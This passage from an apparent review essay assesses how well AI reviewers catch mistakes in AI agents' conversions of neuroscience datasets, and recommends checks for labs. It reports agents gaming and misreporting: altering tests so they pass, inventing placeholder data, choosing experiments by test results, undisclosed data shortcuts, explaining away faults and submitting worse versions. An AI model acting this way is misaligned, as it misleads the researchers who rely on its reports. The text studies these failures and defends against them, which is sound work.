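| Claude and Codex both flag it, with reference | 107 | 191 | 67% | 36% | 6% |
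| Second human | 95 | 59 | 60% | 62% | 6% |

The last column shows how often the decisions a reviewer approved were mistakes. About 13% of all decisions were mistakes, compared with 10% of those that unaided Claude approved, so a user who trusted its approval would have been hardly better off than one without a review.

Zhang and Branson call the unaided reviewers only slightly better than chance. That is fair if the aim is to certify a conversion, but the flags carry some information, since about 30% of them were right, compared with 13% expected from random flagging. The mistakes may also have been harder than average to find, because the agents' instructions had already required two rounds of self-review.

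Codex looks like much the better unaided reviewer, with twice Claude's recall. Most of that comes from flagging more. A measure called d′ separates the ability to tell good work from bad from the willingness to raise a flag:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable decisions that the reviewer flags, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. A reviewer that flags at random has a d′ of zero, however many flags it raises. Unaided Claude and unaided Codex were nearly equal at telling acceptable decisions from unacceptable ones, with d′ values of 0.83 and 0.93, although Claude flagged 8% of acceptable decisions and Codex flagged 22%.

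### What the reference adds

Giving Claude the reference raised its recall from 28% to 72%, but its precision stayed at 34%, so it found many more mistakes and also raised many more false alarms. Codex showed the same pattern.

Zhang and Branson found the AI reviewers rigid and literal, often marking a decision wrong because it differed superficially from the experts'. The reviewers did this even though their instructions included a grade for decisions that were different but equally well justified.

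The reference made the reviewers better at telling mistakes from correct work, as well as more likely to flag problems. Claude with the reference raised slightly fewer false alarms than Codex without it (219 against 234) but caught 25 more mistakes. d′ rose to 1.40 for Claude and 1.58 for Codex.

Counting a decision as a mistake only when both Claude and Codex flagged it helped little. It removed 28 of Claude's 219 false alarms and lost 7 of its correct flags. Codex had raised nearly all the same false alarms, so its second opinion was far from independent. When both AI reviewers had the reference, their grades had a correlation of 0.73 with each other but only about 0.5 with either human's grades.

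### One person's grades as the truth

Branson, the second human reviewer, caught only 60% of the mistakes that Zhang marked, so an excellent AI reviewer could also get a mediocre score against Zhang's marks.

Branson distinguished mistakes from correct work better than any AI reviewer, with a d′ of 1.84. Codex caught 86% of the mistakes, but it raised 469 flags to do so, compared with Branson's 154.

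Some of the false alarms could be real mistakes that Zhang overlooked. But even if all 59 decisions that only Branson flagged were mistakes, and Claude with the reference had flagged every one, only 173 of its 333 flags (52%) would have been right. The same best case is 46% for unaided Codex and 79% for unaided Claude. The figure for unaided Claude is unlikely to be close to the truth, because its grades correlated even less with Branson's (0.18) than with Zhang's (0.24).

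This check can't detect mistakes that both people missed, for example because of a flaw in the reference they were both using.

The humans also had access to the reference, so Branson's results are best compared with those of the AI reviewers that had it too. Zhang and Branson did not measure how many mistakes a neuroscientist would find without a reference, and that person might also miss many.

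### A different company's model, or a second try

Some developers have a model from one company review the work of a model from another, because they expect a model to be too lenient with its own work. Zhang and Branson found no evidence that this helped. The table shows balanced accuracy, which here is the average of the share of mistakes flagged and the share of acceptable decisions approved, so guessing scores 50%.

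| Work by | Reviewed by | Unaided | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude | 60% | 79% |
| Claude Code | Codex | 65% | 78% |
| Codex | Codex | 70% | 77% |
| Codex | Claude | 60% | 71% |

Without the reference, Codex was the better reviewer of both agents' work, including its own. With the reference, each company's model reviewed its own agent's work more accurately than the other company's model did. If models were noticeably lenient with their own work, their reviews of it should have been less accurate than the other model's.

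*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports a similar comparison on short general-purpose programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5. Counting only serious objections, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which read each program eight times, caught 30% of the faulty programs and flagged 16% of the correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught about 4% of the faulty programs and flagged 3% of the correct ones. When minor objections were also counted, Sonnet caught 59% of the faulty programs and flagged 34% of the correct ones, compared with 35% and 19% for GPT-5.6 Terra. A large part of the initial gap therefore came from how serious each model considered the problems it found, which makes the gap weaker evidence for using an outside reviewer.

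The same reviewer can also give a different answer when asked again. Zhang and Branson repeated the reviews that used the reference five times for each of six runs, with identical inputs. The correlation between repeats was 0.79 for Claude and 0.72 for Codex. Both were higher than the agreement between the two humans (0.61), but a decision could still pass one review and fail the next.

Pooling the flags from several reviews can catch more mistakes. Dong's reviewer caught 11% of the faulty programs in one reading and 30% in eight. Each extra reading can also add false alarms, which pooling never removes.

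### Papers, logs and code

Before the neuroscience study, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how much a reviewer needs to see. They examined two systems that automate whole projects in machine learning, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, and looked for four faults:

- Benchmark selection: the system tests its method on datasets that are too easy or unrepresentative.
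- Data leakage: test data get into the training data.
- Metric misuse: the system reports whichever measure makes the result look best.
- Post-hoc selection: the system runs many experiments and reports the one that happened to do best on the test data.

Post-hoc selection, or choosing experiments by their test results, occurred naturally in both systems. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each project and reversed their test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 chose that experiment 49% of the time after the switch and never before it. Luo and colleagues did not find either system training on test data or deliberately misusing metrics. But both systems sometimes used only part of the data, or generated their own, without disclosing it in the finished paper.

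Luo and colleagues tested detection on 200 projects for each fault, half with the fault and half without. When a fault was rare or absent, as leakage was, they planted it by editing the code and logs. They told the reviewer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which fault to look for, and it answered yes or no.

| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with paper, logs and code | Sound projects flagged, with logs and code |
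|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 58% | 73% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 46% | 80% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49% | 74% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 54% | 70% | 27% |
| Overall | 51% | 74% | 30% |

When the reviewer saw only the paper, it did no better than guessing, which would score 50%. Access to the logs and code helped it detect every type of fault, most of all leakage, which is often visible in the code that splits the data.

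An accuracy of 74% sounds better than anything the unaided reviewers achieved in neuroscience, but this was an easier setting because half the projects were faulty. With the logs and code, the reviewer caught 78% of faulty projects and flagged 30% of sound ones. If only 13% of the items had been faulty, as in the conversion benchmark, its precision would have been

(0.13 × 0.78) / (0.13 × 0.78 + 0.87 × 0.30) = 28%

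That is the same as unaided Codex's precision. When mistakes are uncommon, even a moderate false-alarm rate produces more false flags than true ones.

The neuroscience reviewers already had the logs and code, but they needed more than these to catch the mistakes. To spot the reversed IBL choice labels, for example, a reviewer has to look up the convention in the IBL's software instead of trusting the agent's comment.

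### Newer reviewers

The accuracy figures for neuroscience all come from older models. Zhang and Branson have released a second set of reviews by Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, but they have published a comparison with the human grades only for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Other work from 2026 gives some idea of what newer reviewers can do.

The strongest evidence for AI reviewers comes from *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026). One agent, running GLM-5.3, reads the log of a research project piece by piece and proposes violations of good research practice, such as tuning a method on test data. A second, running GPT-5.6 Sol, checks each proposal against the evidence and searches for omissions. Ordinary code checks the numbers and ensures that the first agent covers the whole log. On 60 machine-learning projects annotated by 17 experts, the system had 87% precision and 83% recall.

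These figures are far better than the unaided reviewers' 28% to 34% precision. Newer models and a more thorough procedure probably explain part of the gap, but the tasks also differ. When Siow and colleagues applied the system to 300 more projects, 58% of its findings were misreported work or inflated contributions, which a reviewer can find by comparing the final report with the log. That comparison can miss a false assumption about a dataset, because the assumption may appear consistently in the agent's notes, code and output.

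The test may also have overstated the system's performance. The experts helped refine the list of violations while annotating the same 60 projects, and another AI model decided whether each of the system's findings matched one of the experts'.

Dong tested errors that can't be found by comparing a report with its log and results file. In 25 reports of small scientific calculations, the same wrong number appeared in all three places. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 23 of them, usually after working out the answer from the code. So a reviewer can catch such an error if it can recalculate the result.

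Dong's AI reviewer did much worse when it had to compare many rows of data. Dong damaged 140 tables of 120 rows each, in seven ways. The reviewer flagged 46% of them and only 3% of the undamaged tables. But it caught none of the 20 tables with a shuffled target column (the column to be predicted) and none of the 20 with duplicated rows. A shuffled target column resembles behavioural labels attached to the wrong trials, and duplicated rows resemble the repeated behaviour in the split Allen recordings. Neural datasets also have far more than 120 rows. However, Dong's reviewer had to find these faults by reading, while a coding agent could write a script to look for them.

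How often an AI reviewer flags correct work depends heavily on how the task is described. Dong asked GPT-5.6 Terra to review programs that each carried out one step of a larger scientific problem. When the task description covered the whole problem, the model flagged 69% of correct programs over eight readings, partly because a single step did not solve the whole problem. After Dong rewrote the description to focus on the single step, the model flagged only 36% of correct programs, but the share of faulty programs it caught also fell, from 88% to 73%.

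False alarm rates also vary between models. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test of 12 current models on computer hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct ones. A lab that chooses a reviewer only by how many mistakes it catches could end up with one that rejects much of its correct work.

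### Where AI review is worth using

An unaided review of one conversion typically took Claude about 8 minutes and Codex about 4, while the conversion itself took about an hour. A person reviewing 1,236 decisions can also tire or lose concentration, and an agent can repeat the whole review whenever a new model comes out.

AI reviewers that have a reference are suitable for comparing agents, as Zhang and Branson did with newer models and different prompts. The comparison can be valid even if some verdicts are wrong, as long as the reviewers are about equally strict with every agent.

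However, these scores are not directly equivalent to human grades. The pair of reviewers flagged 24% of the original decisions, nearly twice as many as Zhang, even though both had to agree. The same pair produced Opus 5's 91% average score, so a person might have scored it higher. The revised prompt's clearer definitions may have narrowed the gap between the pair and a human by leaving less room to flag superficial differences from the reference.

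AI reviewers can also answer narrow questions whose answers are easy to check. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes scientists using agents to find the code behind a result and to detect downloads that broke the rules. An ordinary program may be better when the question is precise enough to turn into a rule. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a program and two AI reviewers checked research claims against the same evidence. The program was right in all 504 cases, while the AI reviewers were right in 458 and 385.

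The neuroscience results support using flags made without a reference only as leads for a person to follow up. Unaided Codex flagged about 7 of the 26 decisions in an average run. Someone who checked only those would find about 1.9 of the 3.3 mistakes, about twice the 0.9 they would find by checking 7 decisions at random, provided they know enough to recognise the false alarms. They would still miss about 1.5 mistakes in the average run, all of them in decisions that Codex had approved.

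## Review practices that would catch each kind of mistake

AI reviewers without a reference miss too many mistakes to replace a person. Zhang and Branson recommend that scientists keep checking agents' work by hand and concentrate on the decisions that agents often get wrong. They don't give a procedure for this, and we don't know of any complete procedure that has been tested, but the mistakes they found suggest which checks would work.

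In the table, "partly tested" means some evidence shows that the check, or a very similar one, can expose such mistakes. "Inferred" means the check follows from how the mistake arises.

| Kind of mistake | Check | What it would show | What it would miss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too many neurons or trials removed | Count them before and after every exclusion, by brain area | A large drop that the new analysis does not need | A wrong rule that removes about the right number | Partly tested |
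| Poor units kept | Compare the total with the paper's count of well-isolated neurons | Several times too many units | An excess that happens to match another published number | Partly tested |
| Sessions lost or split | Compare session and animal IDs with the source files | Missing or repeated IDs | Sessions that were never in the download | Partly tested |
| Unsuitable time resolution | Count time bins per trial and process a flat test signal | Lost detail or false peaks | Whether wide bins suit the new question | Partly tested |
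| Misaligned signals | Plot raw and converted signals around known events | A delay, or one that changes during the session | Errors in sessions that nobody plotted | Inferred |
| Poor cleaning | Draw the cleaned trace over the raw one | Impossible jumps or invented values | Rare artefacts | Inferred |
| Wrong behavioural label | Test it against an independent field | Reversed or copied labels | An error that both fields share | Partly tested |
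| Wrong region label | Look up units by ID and compare regions with tissue images and expected activity | Reversed or shuffled labels | Small errors near a boundary | Inferred |

### Before the run

The reviewer should write down what a correct result would look like before seeing the agent's version. A plausible number is harder to question once it is on the screen. The list should include:

- the paper's numbers of animals, sessions, trials and neurons, and whether "neurons" includes multi-unit activity
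- what each value of each label means, and where the original lab defined it
- the event at time zero and the widest acceptable time bin
- the purpose of the new dataset, and therefore which exclusions it needs

The last item might have saved the neurons that Codex removed from the virtual-corridor data under an instruction to match the paper.

The agent needs most of this information too. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* recommends putting the standard for success in the prompt and having several people check the instructions, including specialists, who can spot assumptions that seem too obvious to write down.

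It makes sense to withhold a few numbers from the agent, though. An agent that knows the expected total can adjust its filters until its result matches, so the match proves little. The reviewer could count the neurons in each brain area directly from the raw files and keep those counts private.

The agent should not be able to change the raw files. Zhang and Branson gave their agents read-only access inside a container, an isolated environment with its own software. Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science*, also recommend containers and advise saving a version of working code before an agent edits it, so that a bad change is easy to undo.

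Buccino, Sridhar and colleagues warn in *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data* that small differences in software versions or settings can produce very different results. Their pipeline, from the Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics, runs each step in a container with fixed software. It has processed more than 1,000 recordings, each made with several probes.

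An agent that calls a vetted pipeline has fewer decisions to make than one that writes its own. SpikeLab's developers restricted their agent to approved functions for this reason, and in their small test the agent gave identical values in repeated runs. But a vetted tool fixes only the choices built into it, which may be why requiring the official data libraries did not help Zhang and Branson's agents.

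### While the agent works

A good time for a person to check the agent's work is after it has converted a small sample. Zhang and Branson's agents converted two sessions, tested them and then continued alone. A person who inspected that sample could correct a wrong label before the agent repeated it across hundreds of sessions.

The sample should include unusual sessions. If a fifth of sessions have missing video frames, two sessions chosen at random will both have complete video 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). For the Allen data, the sample needs at least one session from each type of microscope.

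The agent should also run checks of its own. Zhang and Branson's long prompt required it to:

- reload some of the original data without using the conversion script, and compare individual values with the converted file
- compare each major step with the published code
- compare the totals with those in the paper
- look for errors at the beginnings and ends of trials and sessions
- plot every processing step for up to two sessions

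Putting checks in the agent's prompt is one of the few practices that someone has tested. Changing the prompt significantly improved the AI-graded scores, although the prompts differed in more than their checks. The runs that people graded all used the long prompt, but they were rarely free of mistakes. One run discarded nearly all the neurons despite an instruction to compare totals with the paper. The reviewer therefore has to repeat the important comparisons.

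Bridgeford and colleagues advise watching the agent for changes nobody requested and starting a new conversation when the current one fills up with failed attempts. They also warn that agents often make a test pass by altering it or inventing placeholder data. A lab can guard against this by keeping its most important tests in a folder the agent cannot edit.

Some checks should stop the script. Programmers call such a check an assertion. The code that stretched the motion signal in the developing-mouse data had already found that the two signals differed in length. A safer version would have stopped there:

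```
if len(motion) != n_neural_frames:
    raise ValueError("Video frames are missing: find the gaps first")
```

One run in the study, the Opus 5 run that never delivered a dataset, did stop. The agent was converting the virtual-reality recordings from the hippocampus, which cover 152 sessions from 11 mice, when its own consistency check failed. The agent found the cause but did not fix it.

Opus 5's other two runs on the same data passed every outcome check, so the agent was capable of the job. A typical run with this set-up took 51 minutes, so a lab would lose about an hour of computing if the script stopped, or a night if nobody was watching. But the researcher would have a diagnosis and would know that the data were not ready. If the script had ignored the mismatch, the researcher might have received a file that looked complete, with no warning.

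The agent was right to stop when the check failed, but it should not have given up after finding the cause. A sensible instruction would be to fix the problem and rerun every check, or to report exactly what remains unresolved.

Assertions can also stop a correct conversion. A lab might remove a faulty session from its public data after publishing the paper, and a script that required its total to match the published one would then never finish. The script should stop if the data violate a condition that must always hold, such as every neuron having exactly one region label. A difference from a published total should produce a warning for a person to investigate.

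### Counting what each filter removed

For filters, the most useful record is a ledger that lists the number of neurons, trials and sessions before and after every exclusion. This one covers the invented session from the first section, with a hidden filter added at the end:

| Step | Units | Trials | Rule | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released files | 900 | 520 | | |
| Quality control | 110 | 520 | Pass all three IBL tests | Methods section |
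| Reaction time | 110 | 400 | First movement 80 ms to 2 s after the pattern | Methods section |
| Selectivity | 14 | 400 | d′ of at least 0.3 | Analysis for one figure |

Quality control removes far more units than the selectivity rule, but it has a general justification. The selectivity rule comes from a single analysis and depends on the trial labels, so a reviewer should ask why it was used. A ledger with only the first and last unit counts would not show the two steps separately.

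The first row of the ledger has to come from the released files. If it comes from the agent's script, sessions that the script never opened will be missing from both the first row and the last. That matters for the two-context licking data, where several runs kept only 12 of 44 sessions. A breakdown by brain area would also have shown that one Codex run had no neurons from the primary visual cortex.

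Reviewers need to compare the final row with the right number in the paper. For the brain-wide map, that is the count of well-isolated neurons, not the larger figure in the abstract.

Zhang and Branson's outcome checks flagged large losses, which is some evidence that counting works, but those checks compared the results with an expert's conversion. A paper's totals may be less exact, and we don't know how often a reviewer with only the paper would find the same problems.

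Labelling data is safer than deleting it. The pipeline that Buccino and colleagues describe labels each unit according to whether it meets a set of quality thresholds, which by default include limits on contamination from other neurons and on missed spikes. Users can then tighten or loosen the thresholds without sorting the recording again.

### Checking the timing

To check timing, the reviewer plots the raw and converted signals together around events that are easy to recognise, such as the start of a run or the first lick. The plots should cover the beginning and end of the session and both sides of the largest gap. In the invented recording with 30 missing frames, the stretched signal was off by half a second beside the gap but correct at both ends, so a reviewer who looked only at the first and last movements would have approved it. When two clocks drift apart, the error is largest at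 the end.

Artificial signals make some errors easier to see. If every neuron's activity is set to 1, correctly averaged activity should be 1 in every bin. The Codex code added up the frames in each 100-millisecond bin, so it would produce a 2 about once a second for the slower microscope. After conversion, a single pulse placed just before a gap should still be just before it. These tests are easy to write before the agent starts, which is when Bridgeford and colleagues recommend writing tests for code in general.

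Buccino and colleagues use the same principle to evaluate spike sorting. They add artificial spikes to real recordings, run the sorter, and measure how well it recovers them. They know the right answer for the added spikes, and the background noise is still real.

A person should look at the plots, because agents in the fly study often misread the images they had made or explained away the fault. Some evidence suggests that people do better. The person supervising the DANDI notebook generator noticed suspiciously regular spikes and misplaced cell outlines, although nobody measured how many errors that person missed. Plotting a few sessions can miss a problem that occurs only in others, so a program should first search all sessions for gaps and unequal lengths.

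### Testing labels on trials with known answers

A simple test would have caught the reversed IBL choices. In that task, the mouse receives water only if its choice matches the side where the pattern appeared, and the trial table records both the pattern's side and the reward. A reviewer can take every rewarded trial with the pattern on the left and calculate the percentage that the converted file labels as left choices. This doesn't require knowing whether +1 means left or right. The result should be 100%, but reversed labels would make it 0%.

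For the side that a mouse licked, the informative trials are the ones it got wrong, because only there does the lick differ from the instruction. Suppose a copied label is wrong on a share q of trials. The chance of finding at least one error among n random trials is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A reviewer who checks ten trials at random has an 89% chance of finding an error if 20% of trials contain one, but only a 10% chance if 1% do. To expose the copied label, however, a reviewer needs to check only one trial, if they deliberately pick one that the mouse got wrong.

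The runs themselves offer some evidence for cross-checking, since the only two that got the lick direction right had used a second source.

The second source has to be independent. If an agent believes −1 means left, it can reload the raw table, find a −1, calculate the "expected" label from the same belief and report a perfect match. That test confirms the code does what the agent intended, but it can't show that the belief is wrong.

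To catch split sessions, the reviewer should look for entries that share the original session number or contain the same trials at the same times. Either check would have exposed the Allen error, which a comparison of total sessions could miss.

To check region labels, the reviewer can look up several units from each probe by ID in the original table. The units should come from both ends of the probe, because reversing the channel order hardly moves those in the middle. If the lab has released tissue images, the reviewer can then compare the sequence of regions with the probe's track in those images.

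Reviewers can also compare each neuron's assigned location with the recorded activity. Visual cortex should respond soon after a pattern appears, and the dentate gyrus should have strong slow voltage fluctuations. These checks can reveal a reversed probe, but they won't show which side of a boundary a neuron is on. They are also circular if the lab used the same activity to place the boundaries.

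### What format validators test

A lab that stores its results in NWB can check them with two free programs. The validator in PyNWB, NWB's Python library, checks a file against the format's formal definition, including whether required fields exist and contain the right type of data. NWB Inspector looks for signs of poor practice, such as timestamps that run backwards, trials that end before they start, or missing details about the animal.

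Both are worth running because they take little effort and catch real faults. But they can't determine whether +1 means left, whether a filter removed the wrong neurons, or whether a plausible timestamp belongs to a different frame. NWB requires a description for each column in a trial table, which is a good place to explain what the values mean. The validator can confirm that a description exists, but not that it is correct.

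Zhang and Branson's format was simpler, but their results show the same limit. All 48 original runs passed its validation, including those with reversed choices and missing brain areas.

### What repeated runs can reveal

Running the agent several times exposes choices that it does not make consistently. This table summarises the seven decisions that Zhang and Branson describe in detail:

| Decision | Three Claude Code runs | Three Codex runs |
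|---|---|---|
| Which neurons to keep | All acceptable | Three different filters, all mistakes |
| Time resolution of the Allen data | Three different answers, one a mistake | Two alike, one a mistake |
| Missing video frames | One correct, two wrong | All correct |
| Cleaning the tongue trace | Three different methods, one a mistake | Two alike, one a mistake |
| IBL choice labels | All reversed | All correct |
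| Side licked | One correct, two wrong | One correct, two wrong |
| Grouping planes into sessions | All wrong | All wrong |

Claude Code made a mistake on six of these decisions, and its runs disagreed on four of the six. Codex made a mistake on five, and its runs disagreed on four of those. Comparing the two agents would also have exposed the reversed IBL labels. Only the split sessions would have gone unnoticed, because all six runs made the same error. These proportions may overstate how often comparing runs catches mistakes, since Zhang and Branson chose the examples to illustrate their findings and may have favoured cases where the runs differed.

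When runs disagree, the reviewer should investigate rather than accept the majority answer. Four of the six runs had the wrong lick direction, so a majority vote would have given the wrong answer. The reviewer could instead have checked the lick times on the trials that the runs labeled differently, which would have shown which labels were correct.

A program can do much of the comparison by matching trials by their original IDs. If none of the left and right labels match between two runs, one run has probably reversed them. If 80% match, one run may have copied the instruction. The program can list differences in the number of neurons or time bins just as easily. An extra run takes about an hour of unattended computing, so the larger demand is likely to be on a reviewer's time.

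### Before publication

By this stage, the lab should have a record of every decision. In Zhang and Branson's format, each record consists of the decision, the code that carries it out, and the reason for it. For example, according to their record for the Allen data, the only processing was to combine neurons from planes filmed in the same session, because the Allen Institute had already corrected and normalised the signals.

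A reviewer has to check whether the decision in each entry is right and whether the code carries it out. The reversed IBL labels came from a wrong decision, and the split Allen sessions came from code that didn't carry out the decision. It would help to add a fourth part to each entry with the evidence, such as a quotation from the documentation or a line from the original lab's code.

The Transmitter's *Should neuroscientists ‘vibe code’?* recommends keeping a fuller history that includes prompts, model versions, and failed attempts. Its author, Ben Dichter, notes that small changes in a prompt's wording can lead a model to choose different methods. He also wants each line of code to have a named person who can defend it. Dichter runs a company that advises on neurophysiology software and AI, so he has a commercial interest in how labs adopt these tools, though his advice would make them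 more demanding to use.

The lab should then rerun the final script on an untouched copy of the raw data and confirm that it produces the dataset used in the paper. This guards against an agent submitting an earlier or worse version, which happened in the fly study. It also reveals any step that somebody did by hand and forgot to record.

Reproducing a published result from the converted data is another good test if the result depends on the decisions in doubt. For example, a plot of which side neurons prefer would expose reversed choice labels, but a plot of preference strength would not.

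If several choices are defensible, the lab should repeat its main analysis with each of them and report the range of results. This shows readers whether the conclusion depends on a particular time bin or threshold, but it won't find a mistake common to all versions.

### Advice for labs that release data

People who share data can prevent some mistakes before an agent opens the files. Zhang and Branson make four suggestions:

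- Include working code that loads, processes and analyses the data.
- Give variables clear names, or explain them where they appear.
- Supply the processed variables that most users will need.
- Publish expected statistics and other targets for checking a conversion.

They have not tested these suggestions separately. All eight of their datasets came with analysis code, so code alone is not enough. It can still help, since Codex found the correct meaning of the IBL choices in the IBL's own software.

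The worked examples give reasons to think the other suggestions would help somewhat. A field called `instructed_right` would have been harder to mistake for a lick than one called `R`. If the motion signal had already been matched to the microscope frames, no agent would have had to find the gaps. A lab could also publish a short answer key that describes perhaps ten trials in words, giving the side of the pattern, the mouse's choice and the time of the first movement. An agent or a person could check a conversion against it in minutes.

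### Using code that nobody can explain

The firmest guidance is that scientists are responsible for the AI-written code they use. Bridgeford and colleagues argue that scientists must understand this code well enough to defend the method, explain its limits and investigate unexpected results. Their rules are based on experience rather than experiments, and they acknowledge that projects rarely run without problems even when people follow the rules.

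In The Transmitter's *AI-assisted coding*, co-author Russell Poldrack describes asking Claude Code to rewrite a brain-imaging program to run on his Mac's graphics processor, although he was not an expert in programming such hardware. He soon had a working program, but tests showed that it was not using the graphics processor and was much slower than the original. Several hours of debugging revealed that the method he had supplied could not run on that hardware. He concludes that producing code beyond one's own knowledge is dangerous, and that "vibe coding", or letting AI write software with little oversight, is likely to lead to disaster in science.

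Dichter is more optimistic. He gives a qualified yes to whether neuroscientists should vibe code, and he expects AI to open spike sorting to any researcher who can describe the experiment. But he also demands someone who can defend every line of code, and a newcomer who can describe an experiment may not be able to defend a spike sorter.

The Transmitter's *How to collaborate with AI* relies more on automatic tests. The lab behind it wanted an equation for how neurons in the mouse visual cortex respond to the orientation of a pattern. A language model wrote candidate programs, and a fixed program scored how well each one fitted the recordings. The system tried a few hundred candidates in 45 minutes for $8.25 and found an equation that also explained a feature of the whole population's activity. Nobody had to understand the rejected programs, but the researchers valued the winning equation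 partly because it was short enough to explain mathematically.

The disagreement is about when a score can replace understanding. In the visual-cortex project, the score measured how well an equation fitted the data, which was what the lab wanted to know. A conversion has no comparable score, because decoder accuracy can stay the same or even rise when the conversion contains a mistake.

The case for understanding the code is stronger for data conversion, but requiring someone to understand every line is probably stricter than most labs need. A researcher can safely leave the details of a progress bar or a file-saving routine to the agent, but someone has to be able to explain which data the code keeps, how it aligns them and what every label means.

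### Where to spend limited time

The differences between Zhang's and Branson's grades suggest that even experts with a reference solution miss mistakes. A reviewer who has only an afternoon should therefore start with the decisions that could overturn the intended conclusion.

If a claim is about which side neurons prefer, the reviewer should first check the choice labels, the hemisphere and the event used as time zero. If it is about the share of neurons that respond, the reviewer should start with the filters and unit quality. If it is about whether activity comes before or after a movement, the reviewer should start with the clocks and missing frames.

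If the dataset has no single purpose yet, reviewers should do the quickest checks first. Once the ledger exists, comparing it with the paper might take ten minutes, and so might testing the labels against another field. Timing plots for a few well-chosen sessions might take an hour. These times are guesses. All of these checks target mistakes that decoder accuracy can hide. Reading the code line by line takes longer and is more useful once reviewers know from the counts, labels and plots where to look.

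Labs should count review time when they judge whether an agent saves time. Bridgeford and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which AI tools slowed down experienced programmers who believed they were working faster. Agents may be more likely to save time on conversion, because doing it by hand can take days or weeks. Even with a full day of review, a lab could save a lot of time, as long as the reviewer doesn't have to redo most of the work.
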